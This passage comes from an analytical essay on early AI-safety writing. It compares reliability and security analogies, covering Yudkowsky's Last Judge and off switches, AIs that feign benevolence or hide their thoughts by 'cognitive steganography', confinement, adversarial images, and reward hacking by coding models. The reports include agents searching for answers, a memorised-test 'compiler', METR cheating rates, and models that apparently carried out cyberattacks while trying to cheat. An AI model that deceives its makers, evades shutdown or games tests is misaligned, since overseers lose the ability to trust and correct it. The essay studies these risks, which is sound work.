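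Hibbard also wanted a safeguard outside the project. He argued from history that trusting individuals' good intentions is dangerous, and he called for a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could force an unwilling programmer to create a Friendly AI, and that no guidelines he could then write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. He trusted rules imposed on programmers no more than rules imposed on AIs. His answer is a good reason to doubt that a regulator could make a bad project succeed, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could stop one, because stopping a project requires much less understanding.

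### Off switches and the Last Judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes between steering and stopping in its discussion of how programmers might catch their own errors. It proposes that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. For example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the essay's sense Fred wants box B.

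Yudkowsky complained that others who proposed moral principles for AIs never asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. To look for errors he could not see in himself, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared ruining the future. He would not advise them to build their present beliefs into it, so he concluded that he should not build in his own.

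The programmers in this plan do not have to get the procedure exactly right the first time. It only has to work well enough to identify what procedure people would prefer instead. The first attempt still matters, because a procedure that models people very inaccurately may also select a bad replacement.

If people's wishes prove too contradictory or unpredictable, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess. It then calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". It also shuts down or replaces itself if it finds that people would not want it to act on their extrapolated wishes at all.

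Those precautions are part of the AI's own reasoning and could fail along with it, so Yudkowsky also considered checks by people. He argued that the programmers should not set the AI irrevocably in motion until they have verified that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future may look appalling to the Judge. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and a Judge with similar blind spots might veto real progress. Yudkowsky doubted that he himself would get ten out of ten such decisions right, and he left open whether a Judge would be needed.

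Until the final decision, the programmers could switch the AI off, but they must not adjust it to get a result they preferred. Restarting it repeatedly would also let them steer the result, because they could keep going until they liked the answer. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

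He intended the Judge and the switch to catch the mistakes of well-meaning programmers. An AI that had become an opponent could show the Judge a false picture of the future or keep everyone away from the switch.

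## Which threat the founding texts had in mind

Yudkowsky's Last Judge was a safeguard against honest mistakes, but elsewhere he told designers to expect an AI that deceives them. Several other founding texts also describe both dangers, sometimes within a page or two, so it is not obvious which was the main concern.

Writers on AI risk often borrowed from one field to describe a danger that belongs to another. Flight recorders come from aviation, where they help to explain accidents, but Yudkowsky wanted one mainly to catch an AI that had begun to hide its thoughts. It is therefore only partly right that the early writers thought like bridge engineers and that security analogies arrived around 2012 with people who knew cryptography. Counting words such as "bridge" and "attacker" would give a misleading answer, so it is more useful to ask which field each passage borrows from, what causes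 the failure and what remedy it recommends.

### The texts from 2001 to 2013

Four later texts belong with those of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Dai. Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011) rejected attempts to let machines make ethical decisions and called for a new science of safety engineering. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox expanded the argument and added detailed proposals in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) explained why human values are so hard to specify. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records an October discussion in which Karnofsky and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

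| Text | Passage | Borrows from | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Tables of conservative assumptions | Bridge and hardware engineering | Faulty parts, programmers' errors, an AI that hides its thoughts | Overdesign |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Flight recorder | Aviation | An AI turns against its makers and conceals it | A log that nobody can alter |
| Bostrom, 2003 | The paperclip maker | No engineering field | A mistaken top goal, which the AI then defends | A friendly top goal |
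| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Fred's boxes and the Last Judge | Moral philosophy | Programmers are wrong about what is good | Working out what people would want, with a safe shutdown |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | Sections 2 and 5, on bridges and chips | Civil engineering and chip design | Builders do not understand their own design | A design that people can analyse and prove correct |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | Section 7, on the Chicago pile | Nuclear physics | Sudden growth past a threshold | Correct goals before the threshold |
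| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | Section 9, on root access | Computer security | An AI combines small powers into a large one | An AI that does not want to do harm |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Sections 2 and 5, on indifference and Friendly AI | Competition for resources, and chip design | An indifferent AI pretends to be benevolent | Goals that stay stable |
| Yampolskiy, 2011 | Abstract | Safety engineering | An AI becomes unsafe while improving itself | An AI that can prove its own safety |
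| Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 | Sections 3 and 4, on confinement and self-improvement | Safety engineering and computer security | Escape, bugs and hardware faults | Confinement for now, stable goals later |
| Dai, 2012 | Objections to Szabo | Cryptography and computer security | Attackers outpace defenders and subvert minds | Good goals for the AI that dominates |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | Introduction | Moral philosophy and psychology | Values that people have specified wrongly | A theory of what people would ideally prefer |
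| MIRI, 2013 | The text-only adviser | Computer security | A flaw that nobody looked for | Reviewers who try to break proposals |
| Open Philanthropy, 2013 | Exchange on autopilots and Mars robots | Aviation and spaceflight | Programmers misunderstand their AI | Designing for safety from the start |

Several of these passages borrow from neither engineering nor security. Muehlhauser and Helm relied on thought experiments from moral philosophy and on evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics. Bostrom used only the example of a factory that makes paperclips.

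The 2006 draft took its main example of philosophical failure from politics. The first communists sincerely expected people to work shorter hours and be happier under communism. Yudkowsky imagined equally sincere programmers who build such a system into an AI. They would be giving the AI a means instead of an end, and it could not reconsider after learning that the system made people miserable.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story in which the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers have 200 photographs, half of them with tanks. They train the network on 100 and it classifies the other 100 perfectly, but it does no better than chance on the Army's own pictures. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might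 be apocryphal, although the type of failure is real.

In both examples, the disaster comes from people who think they understand what they have built. Nobody wants to do harm or is looking for a weakness to exploit.

### Faulty hardware and hidden thoughts

Yudkowsky listed faulty hardware in the second of his 2001 tables, only two rows above an AI that hides its thoughts. In the row between them, he called for a design that works on "untrusted hardware" spread over the Internet. A reliability engineer would worry that such computers might break down, while a security engineer would worry that their owners might tamper with the program. The table does not distinguish these worries because it sorts assumptions only by how difficult they make the design.

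This works as a checklist, since a careful designer should consider every row whatever its cause. But a safeguard against one danger becomes unreliable when it depends on something that another row rules out. Yudkowsky expected observers to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that affected Friendliness. An AI that can hide its thoughts may also be able to hide its mistakes, in which case seeing few mistakes no longer shows that nothing is wrong.

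Another pair of assumptions concerns a world with many AIs. The optimistic assumption is that a major unFriendly action would need a majority vote of the AI population. The conservative one is that a single unFriendly AI, possibly among millions, can severely damage humanity. Suppose there are a million AIs, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming unFriendly. An unFriendly majority is then practically impossible, but the chance of at least one unFriendly AI is about 63%. Reliability engineers would compare the first case to a rope, which holds until many strands have snapped, and the second to a chain, which breaks if any link fails.

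The arithmetic works without an attacker, but the amount of damage depends on whether there is one. One broken calculator among a million does hardly any harm, but one bad AI could do great harm because it would pursue its goal competently.

In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky gave a good reason for considering both dangers together. He said that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong values. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit and makes an AI revise its beliefs in the wrong direction whenever it sees evidence. Its predictions fail, the parts of the system that still work can detect this, and the AI soon stops working. If the fault instead changes a tenth of the AI's goals, no observation will ever contradict the new goals. The other nine tenths give the AI no obvious reason to object, and it continues to plan as well as before.

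A chance fault in an AI's goals could produce a capable opponent, whereas one in a bridge makes the bridge weaker. Yudkowsky was therefore justified in moving from faulty hardware to hidden thoughts. The two problems still need different remedies, because error-correcting memory can prevent a bit from flipping but does nothing about an AI whose goals have already changed.

### An opponent's strength as a load

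Section 9 of the 2006 draft switches from one kind of analogy to the other within a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks very fast but has no way to act on the physical world. It learns to design proteins, orders them from laboratories that deliver by courier, and uses them to build its first crude molecular machines. He guessed that this might take about a week. For an AI running at a million times human speed, a week would equal about 19,000 years of thought, and he supposed that it might find a better plan in that time.

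He compared this to combining weak vulnerabilities in a computer system to obtain root access, the unrestricted control normally reserved for an administrator. If no single flaw grants this access, an intruder might use a fault in a website to run a program with an ordinary user's rights, then use a fault in another program to alter a file that only the administrator should touch. If the defenders close one path, the intruder tries another.

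This analogy is borrowed from the security field and also describes a security threat. Yudkowsky then compared the AI's powers to magic, in the sense that a wolf cannot understand how a gun works, and called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption" that exposes broken designs. He was treating the opponent's strength as a load that the designer deliberately overestimates, like the heavy trucks on the toll bridge. In 2001 he had similarly called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force.

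But power does not behave quite like weight. A bridge that holds sixty tons will also hold thirty, whereas an AI that would behave well with unlimited power might behave badly with less. Suppose that an AI in charge of an epidemic ranks the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. It cures everyone with a harmless drug.
2. It ends the epidemic by killing the people who are infected.
3. It does nothing, and most patients recover.

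The AI finds the drug if it has unlimited power, but if it is not clever enough to find it, it kills the patients, because it prefers that to doing nothing.

In general, such an AI chooses the highest-ranked outcome within its reach. Imagining it with unlimited power therefore tests only whether its top-ranked outcome is acceptable. To be safe at every level of power, the AI must rank every acceptable outcome above every unacceptable one and always have an acceptable one within reach.

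Yudkowsky's assumption justifies rejecting a design, since an AI that would do harm if nothing could stop it has the wrong goals, but it doesn't justify approving one. The 2006 draft claims only that the assumption exposes broken designs. In his earlier comparison with a bridge built for tanks, Yudkowsky went further and suggested that an AI that stays Friendly with great power would probably be Friendly with little.

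The next section of the draft returns to threats that arise by chance. Yudkowsky considered a world in which a single bad AI could destroy humanity and no good AI could prevent people from building one. He compared it to dealing cards from a pack until the ace of clubs turns up. Nobody is looking for the ace, but it always appears eventually, on average after about half the pack.

The two comparisons are compatible because they apply to different things. The pack of cards represents the world's AI projects, some of which will make a bad AI through carelessness, and the intruder represents such an AI once it exists.

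### Indifference and feigned benevolence

Yudkowsky and colleagues titled a section of their 2010 paper "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and saw the danger as competition for resources. A superintelligent AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own and leave too little for people to live on. In the same section, they warned that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful".

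An AI cannot achieve its goal if its makers destroy it, so that goal alone gives it a reason to pretend to behave well until they no longer can. Suppose it would get 1,000 units of whatever it values by waiting until nobody can stop it, and 1 unit by taking what it can today and getting caught. Waiting is better if its chance of reaching the point where nobody can stop it is above one in a thousand.

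An indifferent AI can therefore deceive people as thoroughly as a malicious one. Anderson and Needham likewise did not ask whether Charlie disliked Alice.

The step from indifference to deception is justified, but it relies on conditions that the paper leaves implicit. The AI must know that its makers could destroy it, care about long-term results, and be good enough at concealment to fool its makers. The network in the tank story met none of these conditions, and it failed because nobody had noticed that the weather differed between the photos with tanks and those without.

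This change of threat also affects which evidence is reassuring. A long record of good behaviour is evidence of reliability in a machine that fails by accident. But if a friendly AI and a deceptive one would both be certain to pass a test, a pass doesn't change the odds that the AI is friendly.

The 2010 paper's remedy fits this problem better than testing would. The paper proposes examining an AI's code to obtain guarantees about what the AI is trying to do. Its example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have determined by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but they might have found that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones.

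The paper's argument for strong guarantees comes from reliability engineering. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million successive changes to its code, and none of them can be allowed to cause a catastrophe. A one-in-a-million risk at each change would again produce a total risk of about 63%. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky had wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion changes. To keep the total risk the same, each change would have to be a thousand times safer.

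So the paper describes a deceptive opponent and prescribes something like the verification of a computer chip. This combination is reasonable if people inspect the AI while its goals are still good, because it then has no reason to interfere. If its goals are already bad, it may have arranged what the inspectors see.

### Labels that did not match

Over the next three years, some writers named their work after one field while describing the threat that belongs to the other.

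Yampolskiy and Fox used the heading "AI Safety Engineering" for a section that is mostly about confining a hostile AI. They discussed sealed hardware, covert channels, questions that the AI may answer with only a few bits, and ways to recognise software agents that disguise their identity. They presented confinement as a computer security challenge, and their topics differ from what a reader who knew safety engineering from bridges or reactors would expect.

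The label described one section poorly, but the argument did not depend on it. Yampolskiy and Fox called confinement a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence. They ultimately wanted an AI with safe and stable goals from the beginning, and in setting out that aim they worried about single bugs, random hardware errors and short circuits, which safety engineers would find familiar.

In 2013 MIRI published the reverse case, a post in which Muehlhauser recommended the security mindset but used a main example with no attacker. The example came from Viliam Bur, who was responding to a proposal for a program that gives text-only answers. The program prints whichever answer it predicts will achieve the questioner's goal. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then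 commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

The fault is in the stated goal, which mentions the disease and the price but not the patient's survival. The program's makers needed a better account of what patients want. Stronger confinement would not have helped, since the program did its damage through the one channel they had left open on purpose.

Muehlhauser's use of the term is still justified as advice on reviewing proposals, but it misleads readers if they conclude that the remedy is also the one they would use against an attacker. Muehlhauser did not separate the two fields carefully. Near the end of the post, he referred to results that might help with "AI security, safety, reliability, or 'friendliness'", as though the differences mattered little.

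### Which analogy dominated

Reliability analogies dominate the early technical passages, at least among comparisons with engineering. The toll bridge, the flipped bits, the 30-ton bridge and the verified chip all belong to this group, and they shaped the remedies that Yudkowsky recommended. In 2001, before listing any dangers, he described perfect software. It would take twenty lines of code and run on an unreliable old computer. Its designers would know, and could easily explain, why it was perfectly reliable. No programmer would be able to break it, and the programmer he had in mind was a clumsy colleague rather than a thief.

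Yudkowsky expected a capable opponent from the beginning, though he rarely described it in the language of computer security. The AI in the 2001 tables can hide its thoughts and rewrite its own goals. He treated this opponent as something that builders would create by failing, not as an enemy already waiting for them. In 2008, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he imagined AI researchers saying "Oops" just before they killed six billion people.

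Explicit security analogies are older than the simple history suggests. Yudkowsky wrote of an AI "hacking" into people's minds in 2002, and his passage on root access comes from a 2006 draft. Near the end of that draft, he observed that a weapon usually takes less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and armies used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. Dai made a similar argument about computer security six years later.

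Such comparisons were occasional before the end of 2010. The 2010 paper mentions computer security once, in a list of tools for modelling risk that also includes game theory, evolutionary analysis and economics. Christiano's cryptographic boxes, Szabo's case for better locks, Dai's reply, the confinement proposals and Muehlhauser's post all followed within about three years. It is fair to say that security analogies became prominent in 2012 and 2013, although they were already in use before then.

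The change probably happened mainly because different people were writing. Dai, Szabo and Yampolskiy had all worked on security problems of some kind, and Muehlhauser was quoting a security expert. The danger they described changed much less than the vocabulary. An AI that outwits its makers was already one row in a table in 2001, and in 2012 it was the main subject of a debate.

Writers also continued to use the older analogies. In October 2013 Muehlhauser compared safe AI with autopilot software, whose designers accept a less convenient architecture in exchange for guarantees about what the system will not do. He then compared it with sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and add spare hardware in case of cosmic rays. Yudkowsky thought that Mars probes and Space Shuttle software might be useful "intuition pumps" for people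 who did not yet know how much work such projects require. He considered AI harder because a superintelligence would modify itself and operate in conditions that no earlier test had covered.

Steinhardt objected that the builders of a Mars rover can exploit its very restricted surroundings. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Muehlhauser agreed that the comparison did not generalise, and concluded that a superintelligence would need much more work than a rover. His reply is reasonable about the amount of work, but Steinhardt was also questioning the kind of work, since methods that succeed in a nearly empty environment may be the wrong starting point for a crowded one.

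In the same conversation Amodei asked whether an AI with a faulty picture of the world might fail before it could do much damage. Yudkowsky answered that he feared failures of "programmer understanding of the AI" rather than such faults. In these failures, the system works well but its makers are wrong about what it is working towards. Security analogies were already common by then, but the failure he named was still a mistake by the builders.

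On this evidence, the founding texts mostly describe a design error that creates an opponent. They use reliability analogies to explain how the error comes about and security analogies to explain why people might be unable to correct it afterwards. Much of this pattern comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote or co-wrote half of the passages in the table. Dai and Szabo, who came to the subject from cryptography, began with the opponent and said much less about how anyone would come to build it.

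### Probes, reactors and computer security together

After 2013 Yudkowsky and those around him increasingly used the analogies side by side. One example in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* comes from spaceflight. Programmers discover that a space probe's operating system will crash if the seven other planets ever line up perfectly. According to Arbital, NASA's methods require them to fix the fault even though this will not happen during the mission, because the operating system is not supposed to crash.

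Some security engineers follow much the same rule as NASA, although NASA has no intelligent adversary in mind. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be extremely secure, treat every bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however unusual the circumstances. A crash shows that the program can behave in ways its designers did not intend, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

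Arbital applied the rule to AI in what it called the Omni Test. An AI fails the test if it would hurt people given omniscience and omnipotence. Such an AI has a bug even if it will never have those powers, just as the probe has a bug even if the planets never line up. The test restates the 2006 assumption of absolute power, with a spacecraft and a secure operating system in place of the bridge. It has the same limitation, because an AI that passes could still rank killing the patients above doing nothing.

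The AI appeared more prominently as an opponent in a summary of Yudkowsky's views that the economist Bryan Caplan discussed on the economics website Econlib (2016). In the summary, an AI that wants to make paperclips persuades its programmers that it is friendly and uses "cognitive steganography" to hide its real thoughts inside innocent-looking ones. It shows no disagreement until it is nearly certain to win from its first open strike. Caplan responded to this point with "Agree." In 2001 the same behaviour had been one assumption among many.

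In a talk at Stanford the same year, Yudkowsky used each comparison to make a different point. He compared AI to a rocket because great power puts a design under stresses that ordinary use does not. He compared it to a space probe because a failure may leave the system impossible to reach for repair. He drew the comparison to cryptography because an AI that had gone wrong might search for ways around its safeguards. He added that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right.

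His two 2017 dialogues on the security mindset were mainly about computer security. They distinguish ordinary paranoia, in which a programmer imagines particular attacks and blocks each one, from a deeper caution that makes a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. This caution is closer to a bridge engineer's safety margin than the term "security mindset" suggests, since both are meant to protect against dangers nobody has thought of.

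*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) treats building a superintelligence as a problem that combines the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers cannot reach a probe after launch. A reactor can change faster than its operators respond, with little room for error. In computer security, attackers seek out the odd cases that normal use would never reveal.

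Each analogy used in this way represents a stated difficulty, which meets part of the requirement in Anderson and Needham's Explicitness Principle. But engineers in the older fields have advantages that partly make up for these difficulties. Probe designers know a great deal about the empty space their probe will cross. Fermi could measure how close his pile was to the threshold, and delayed neutrons gave him time to stop it. Cryptographers can publish a cipher and let their colleagues attack it for years before anyone relies on it.

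If a writer takes only the difficulties from each field and leaves out the advantages, AI will look worse than all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that the builders of a superintelligence would have none of those advantages. That depends on how well people can measure, test and correct AI systems, which we can't learn from the history of probes, reactors and ciphers.

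## Whether flaws are met by chance or found by search

Large programs and long bridges all have flaws. How much a flaw matters depends on whether it is met by chance or found by search. Truck drivers do not look for a bridge's weakest girder, but a thief with a card encoder looks for the one field on the card that nobody protected. Murphy's computer differs from Satan's in the same way, and some arithmetic shows how much this matters.

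### One input in a million

Suppose one in a million of a system's possible inputs makes it fail, and call this fraction p. A single random input is harmless with probability 1 − p, so N independent random inputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a system fails on one in a million inputs, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 random uses is about 1%. An attacker who can try 10 million random inputs has about a 99.995% chance of finding a failure. A reliability engineer and a security engineer can therefore agree on the failure rate and still disagree about whether the system is safe.

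If engineers make the flaw ten times rarer, the risk over 10,000 random uses falls to about 0.1%. An attacker who tries 10 million inputs still has a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and trying ten times as many brings his chance back to 99.995%. To limit his chance to 1% over 10 million tries, the engineers would have to reduce p to about one in a billion.

The formula also leaves out some of the attacker's advantages. He can repeat a successful input as often as he likes, whereas a user who hits the flaw by accident will probably not hit it again. He may also learn from failed attempts. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, too many to try by hand, but if each dial clicks faintly at the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred tries.

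### Three safeguards

Engineers often deal with rare failures by adding safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. Someone who tried 10 million random inputs would have a 1% chance of getting past all three.

But if the same inputs defeat all three safeguards, as the same velocity reading shut down both guidance units on Ariane 5, the combined failure rate is one in a thousand, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not lower it. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 10,000 tries succeeds is 99.995%.

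Safeguards with different weaknesses can also fail if an attacker can work on them one at a time. If each safeguard stays open once defeated, he needs about 1,000 tries for each on average, or 3,000 altogether, instead of a billion. An intruder who combines several small flaws to gain root access works this way.

### An optimizer without malice

The formula does not depend on the searcher's motives. Suppose a digital map shows a bridge that does not exist. A driver who wanders at random will rarely reach it. A route planner, however, compares thousands of routes and picks the fastest, so it will send drivers to the bridge whenever crossing there seems to save time, without any intent to harm them.

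If the map instead leaves out a real bridge, the planner never routes anyone across it. Drivers lose a few minutes, and more searching does not make the error worse.

The argument that an optimizer finds flaws the way an attacker does therefore holds only if flawed options score higher than sound ones on the optimizer's measure. The table gives the probability that an optimizer picks a flawed option when one option in a thousand is flawed.

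| Options compared | Flawed ones score higher | All score the same | Flawed ones score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | practically zero |

When flawed options score higher, the optimizer picks one whenever its search includes one, so the original formula applies. When all options score the same, it effectively chooses among them at random. When flawed options score lower, it picks one only if every option it has examined is flawed, so searching more makes a flawed choice less likely.

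The condition clearly holds for the text-only adviser that drives a patient to suicide, because a fatal answer could score higher than any treatment on the adviser's measure.

A weaker version of the condition holds much more widely, because an optimizer favours any option that its measure overrates. Suppose that all the options are equally good and that the measure's random errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest scorer is overrated by about 1.5 points among 10 options, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million.

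But an overrated option may only be disappointing. To argue that it would be catastrophic, a writer has to show that the measure leaves out something vital and that the optimizer can gain by sacrificing it. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers an extreme case, in which someone searches all possible future worlds for one that meets a list of criteria. Unless the list is perfect, some terrible worlds also meet it, and an unconstrained search will eventually find one. The essay first imagines an evil AI that designs such a world to deceive people, then points out that the search would find it even without the AI.

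A commenter on Arbital accepted part of this reasoning, finding it sensible to assume that an optimizer might optimize very well, but much more speculative to assume that training an impressive AI may produce a malicious superintelligence. In the first case, people regret getting exactly what they told the machine to pursue, whereas in the second the machine has acquired some other goal.

Yudkowsky replied that both problems call for something like a cryptographer's thinking. Designers who try to foresee what an optimizer will choose are pitting their own ability to search the options against the machine's. If they forbid one bad option, the optimizer will move to the nearest one they have not forbidden, much as the route planner would turn to the next error on the map after somebody deleted the false bridge. He also expected a sufficiently advanced AI with the wrong goal to pretend to have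 the right one. This last point requires an opponent, so evidence that search finds flaws without malice supports only the rest of his reply.

### Tanks, clouds and hospitals

Some failures occur without bad luck or a deliberate search for flaws. In Yudkowsky's story of the camouflaged tanks, the network classified all 100 test photographs correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 10^30 attempts, so the researchers had good evidence that the network could sort photographs like the ones they had taken.

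The tank classifier failed on the Army's photographs because tanks were no longer correlated with cloudy skies, and its error rate rose from nearly zero to about one half. It would have done just as badly on another set of Army photographs, so the failure was not bad luck, and nobody had been searching for photographs that would fool it.

In the formula, p is a fraction of the inputs that occur under particular conditions. When the conditions change, p changes, and the old tests don't show its new value. A larger safety margin would not have helped the researchers, but they could have found the problem without an attacker by testing on photographs of tanks in sunshine.

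The tank story may be apocryphal, but a documented medical case closely resembles it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review published by MIRI, cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the models had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

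A powerful optimizer can expose flaws through both a change of conditions and a search. As the AI in the smiling-face example grows more powerful, it gains access to flawed options and searches among them. Yudkowsky used the tank story to introduce this danger, but the network in that story only classified pictures and did not choose among plans.

### Searched and random changes to an image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues directly measured the difference between meeting flaws by chance and finding them by search. They used networks that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, with each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

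For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f assign the label l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel within the allowed range. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so they used a standard optimization method that uses the network's error to decide how to adjust each pixel, much as a thief uses the clicks of a dial to work out a safe's combination.

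Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of 0.06, reduced one simple digit classifier's accuracy to zero, though people could still read the digits easily. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, nearly 17 times as large, made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%. In a network trained on photographs, barely visible changes caused every altered picture in a randomly chosen set to be classified as an ostrich.

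Szegedy and colleagues described these images as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. They suggested a comparison with the rational numbers, which can be found as close as you like to any point on a line, although a point chosen at random is almost certain not to be rational. Similarly, almost every image might have a misleading neighbour even if random noise practically never produced one. They said they did not know how common such images were.

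The experiments also bear on the three safeguards. Szegedy and colleagues trained two different networks on one half of the digits and a third network on the other half. They searched for changes that fooled the first network, enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1, and tested all three networks on the resulting images. The first network misclassified 100% of them, the second 98% and the third 43%. Random noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.6%, 2.8% and 2.7%.

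If errors under random noise were independent, all three networks would be wrong together on about two images in 100,000. With changes found by search, all three were wrong together on at least 41% of the images. Before the researchers enlarged those changes, the second and third networks misread only 26% and 6% of the images, so the overlap was much smaller. Even so, an attacker could practise on one network before attacking another.

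This result supports the security analogy for anyone who expects attackers. It is weaker evidence about AI that goes wrong by itself, because the researchers searched for the images and the network only received them. The effect was not limited to early networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still addressed it more than twelve years later.

### Models that look for the answers

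Language models that write software provide better evidence about optimizers. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and the score usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes pass the tests without doing the work, for instance by finding a copy of the solution. Researchers call this reward hacking.

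The condition about scores implies that models should cheat mostly on hard tasks. Cheating gains nothing on an easy task, because honest work passes the tests, but a successful cheat scores higher on a hard task, where honest work often fails.

Gui (2026) reports this pattern in *Coding or Cheating?*. Gui ran eight models three times each on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. The published solutions were no longer in the project files, and the models had no Internet access. Gui's definition of cheating excluded ordinary inspection of a project's history and solutions remembered from training.

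Nearly every model still went looking for the answer, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The models tried this less often on the easier tasks. One model guessed that it was taking a benchmark test and that the solution might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched several places, found nothing and went back to the task.

None of these searches could succeed, because Gui had removed what the models were searching for. When p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)^N is also zero for any N. Removing a flaw completely therefore protects against any amount of search, unlike making it rare, but a designer can remove only the flaws that somebody has thought of.

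Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, had only one recorded instance of searching. It was on a task about a faulty build system, where looking through the installed packages was a reasonable part of the job. Gui concluded that the cheating reported in earlier Claude models was no longer a problem in recent ones.

An audit that Rogero describes makes this doubtful. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had an AI review 731 runs of the same model at its "Max" setting on a public benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The setups differed in their tasks, tools and access to answers, so a model's good behaviour in one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

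Instructions have had little effect on reward hacking in some tests. Rogero reproduces results from 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. No version of the prompt brought the rate below 70%.

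METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR later recorded the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how evaluators treated the cheating.

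In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims. Rogero reports that the models were apparently trying to cheat on tests. Even if that was their only aim, the victims needed the same defences as they would against criminals.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) rewrote programming tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail such a test, so any model that passes has cheated. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more, with Claude models as the exception.

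Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They set 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, and gave the models visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. They measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

All the models did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, and the more capable ones had smaller gaps. The gap was larger on bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

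That program was plainly a cheat, but a gap can also appear when an agent builds sound parts and fails to connect them properly. Fox would have recognised that as an ordinary engineering failure. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, so their figures overstate how much of the problem comes from exploiting the tests.

### Whether training is like an opponent

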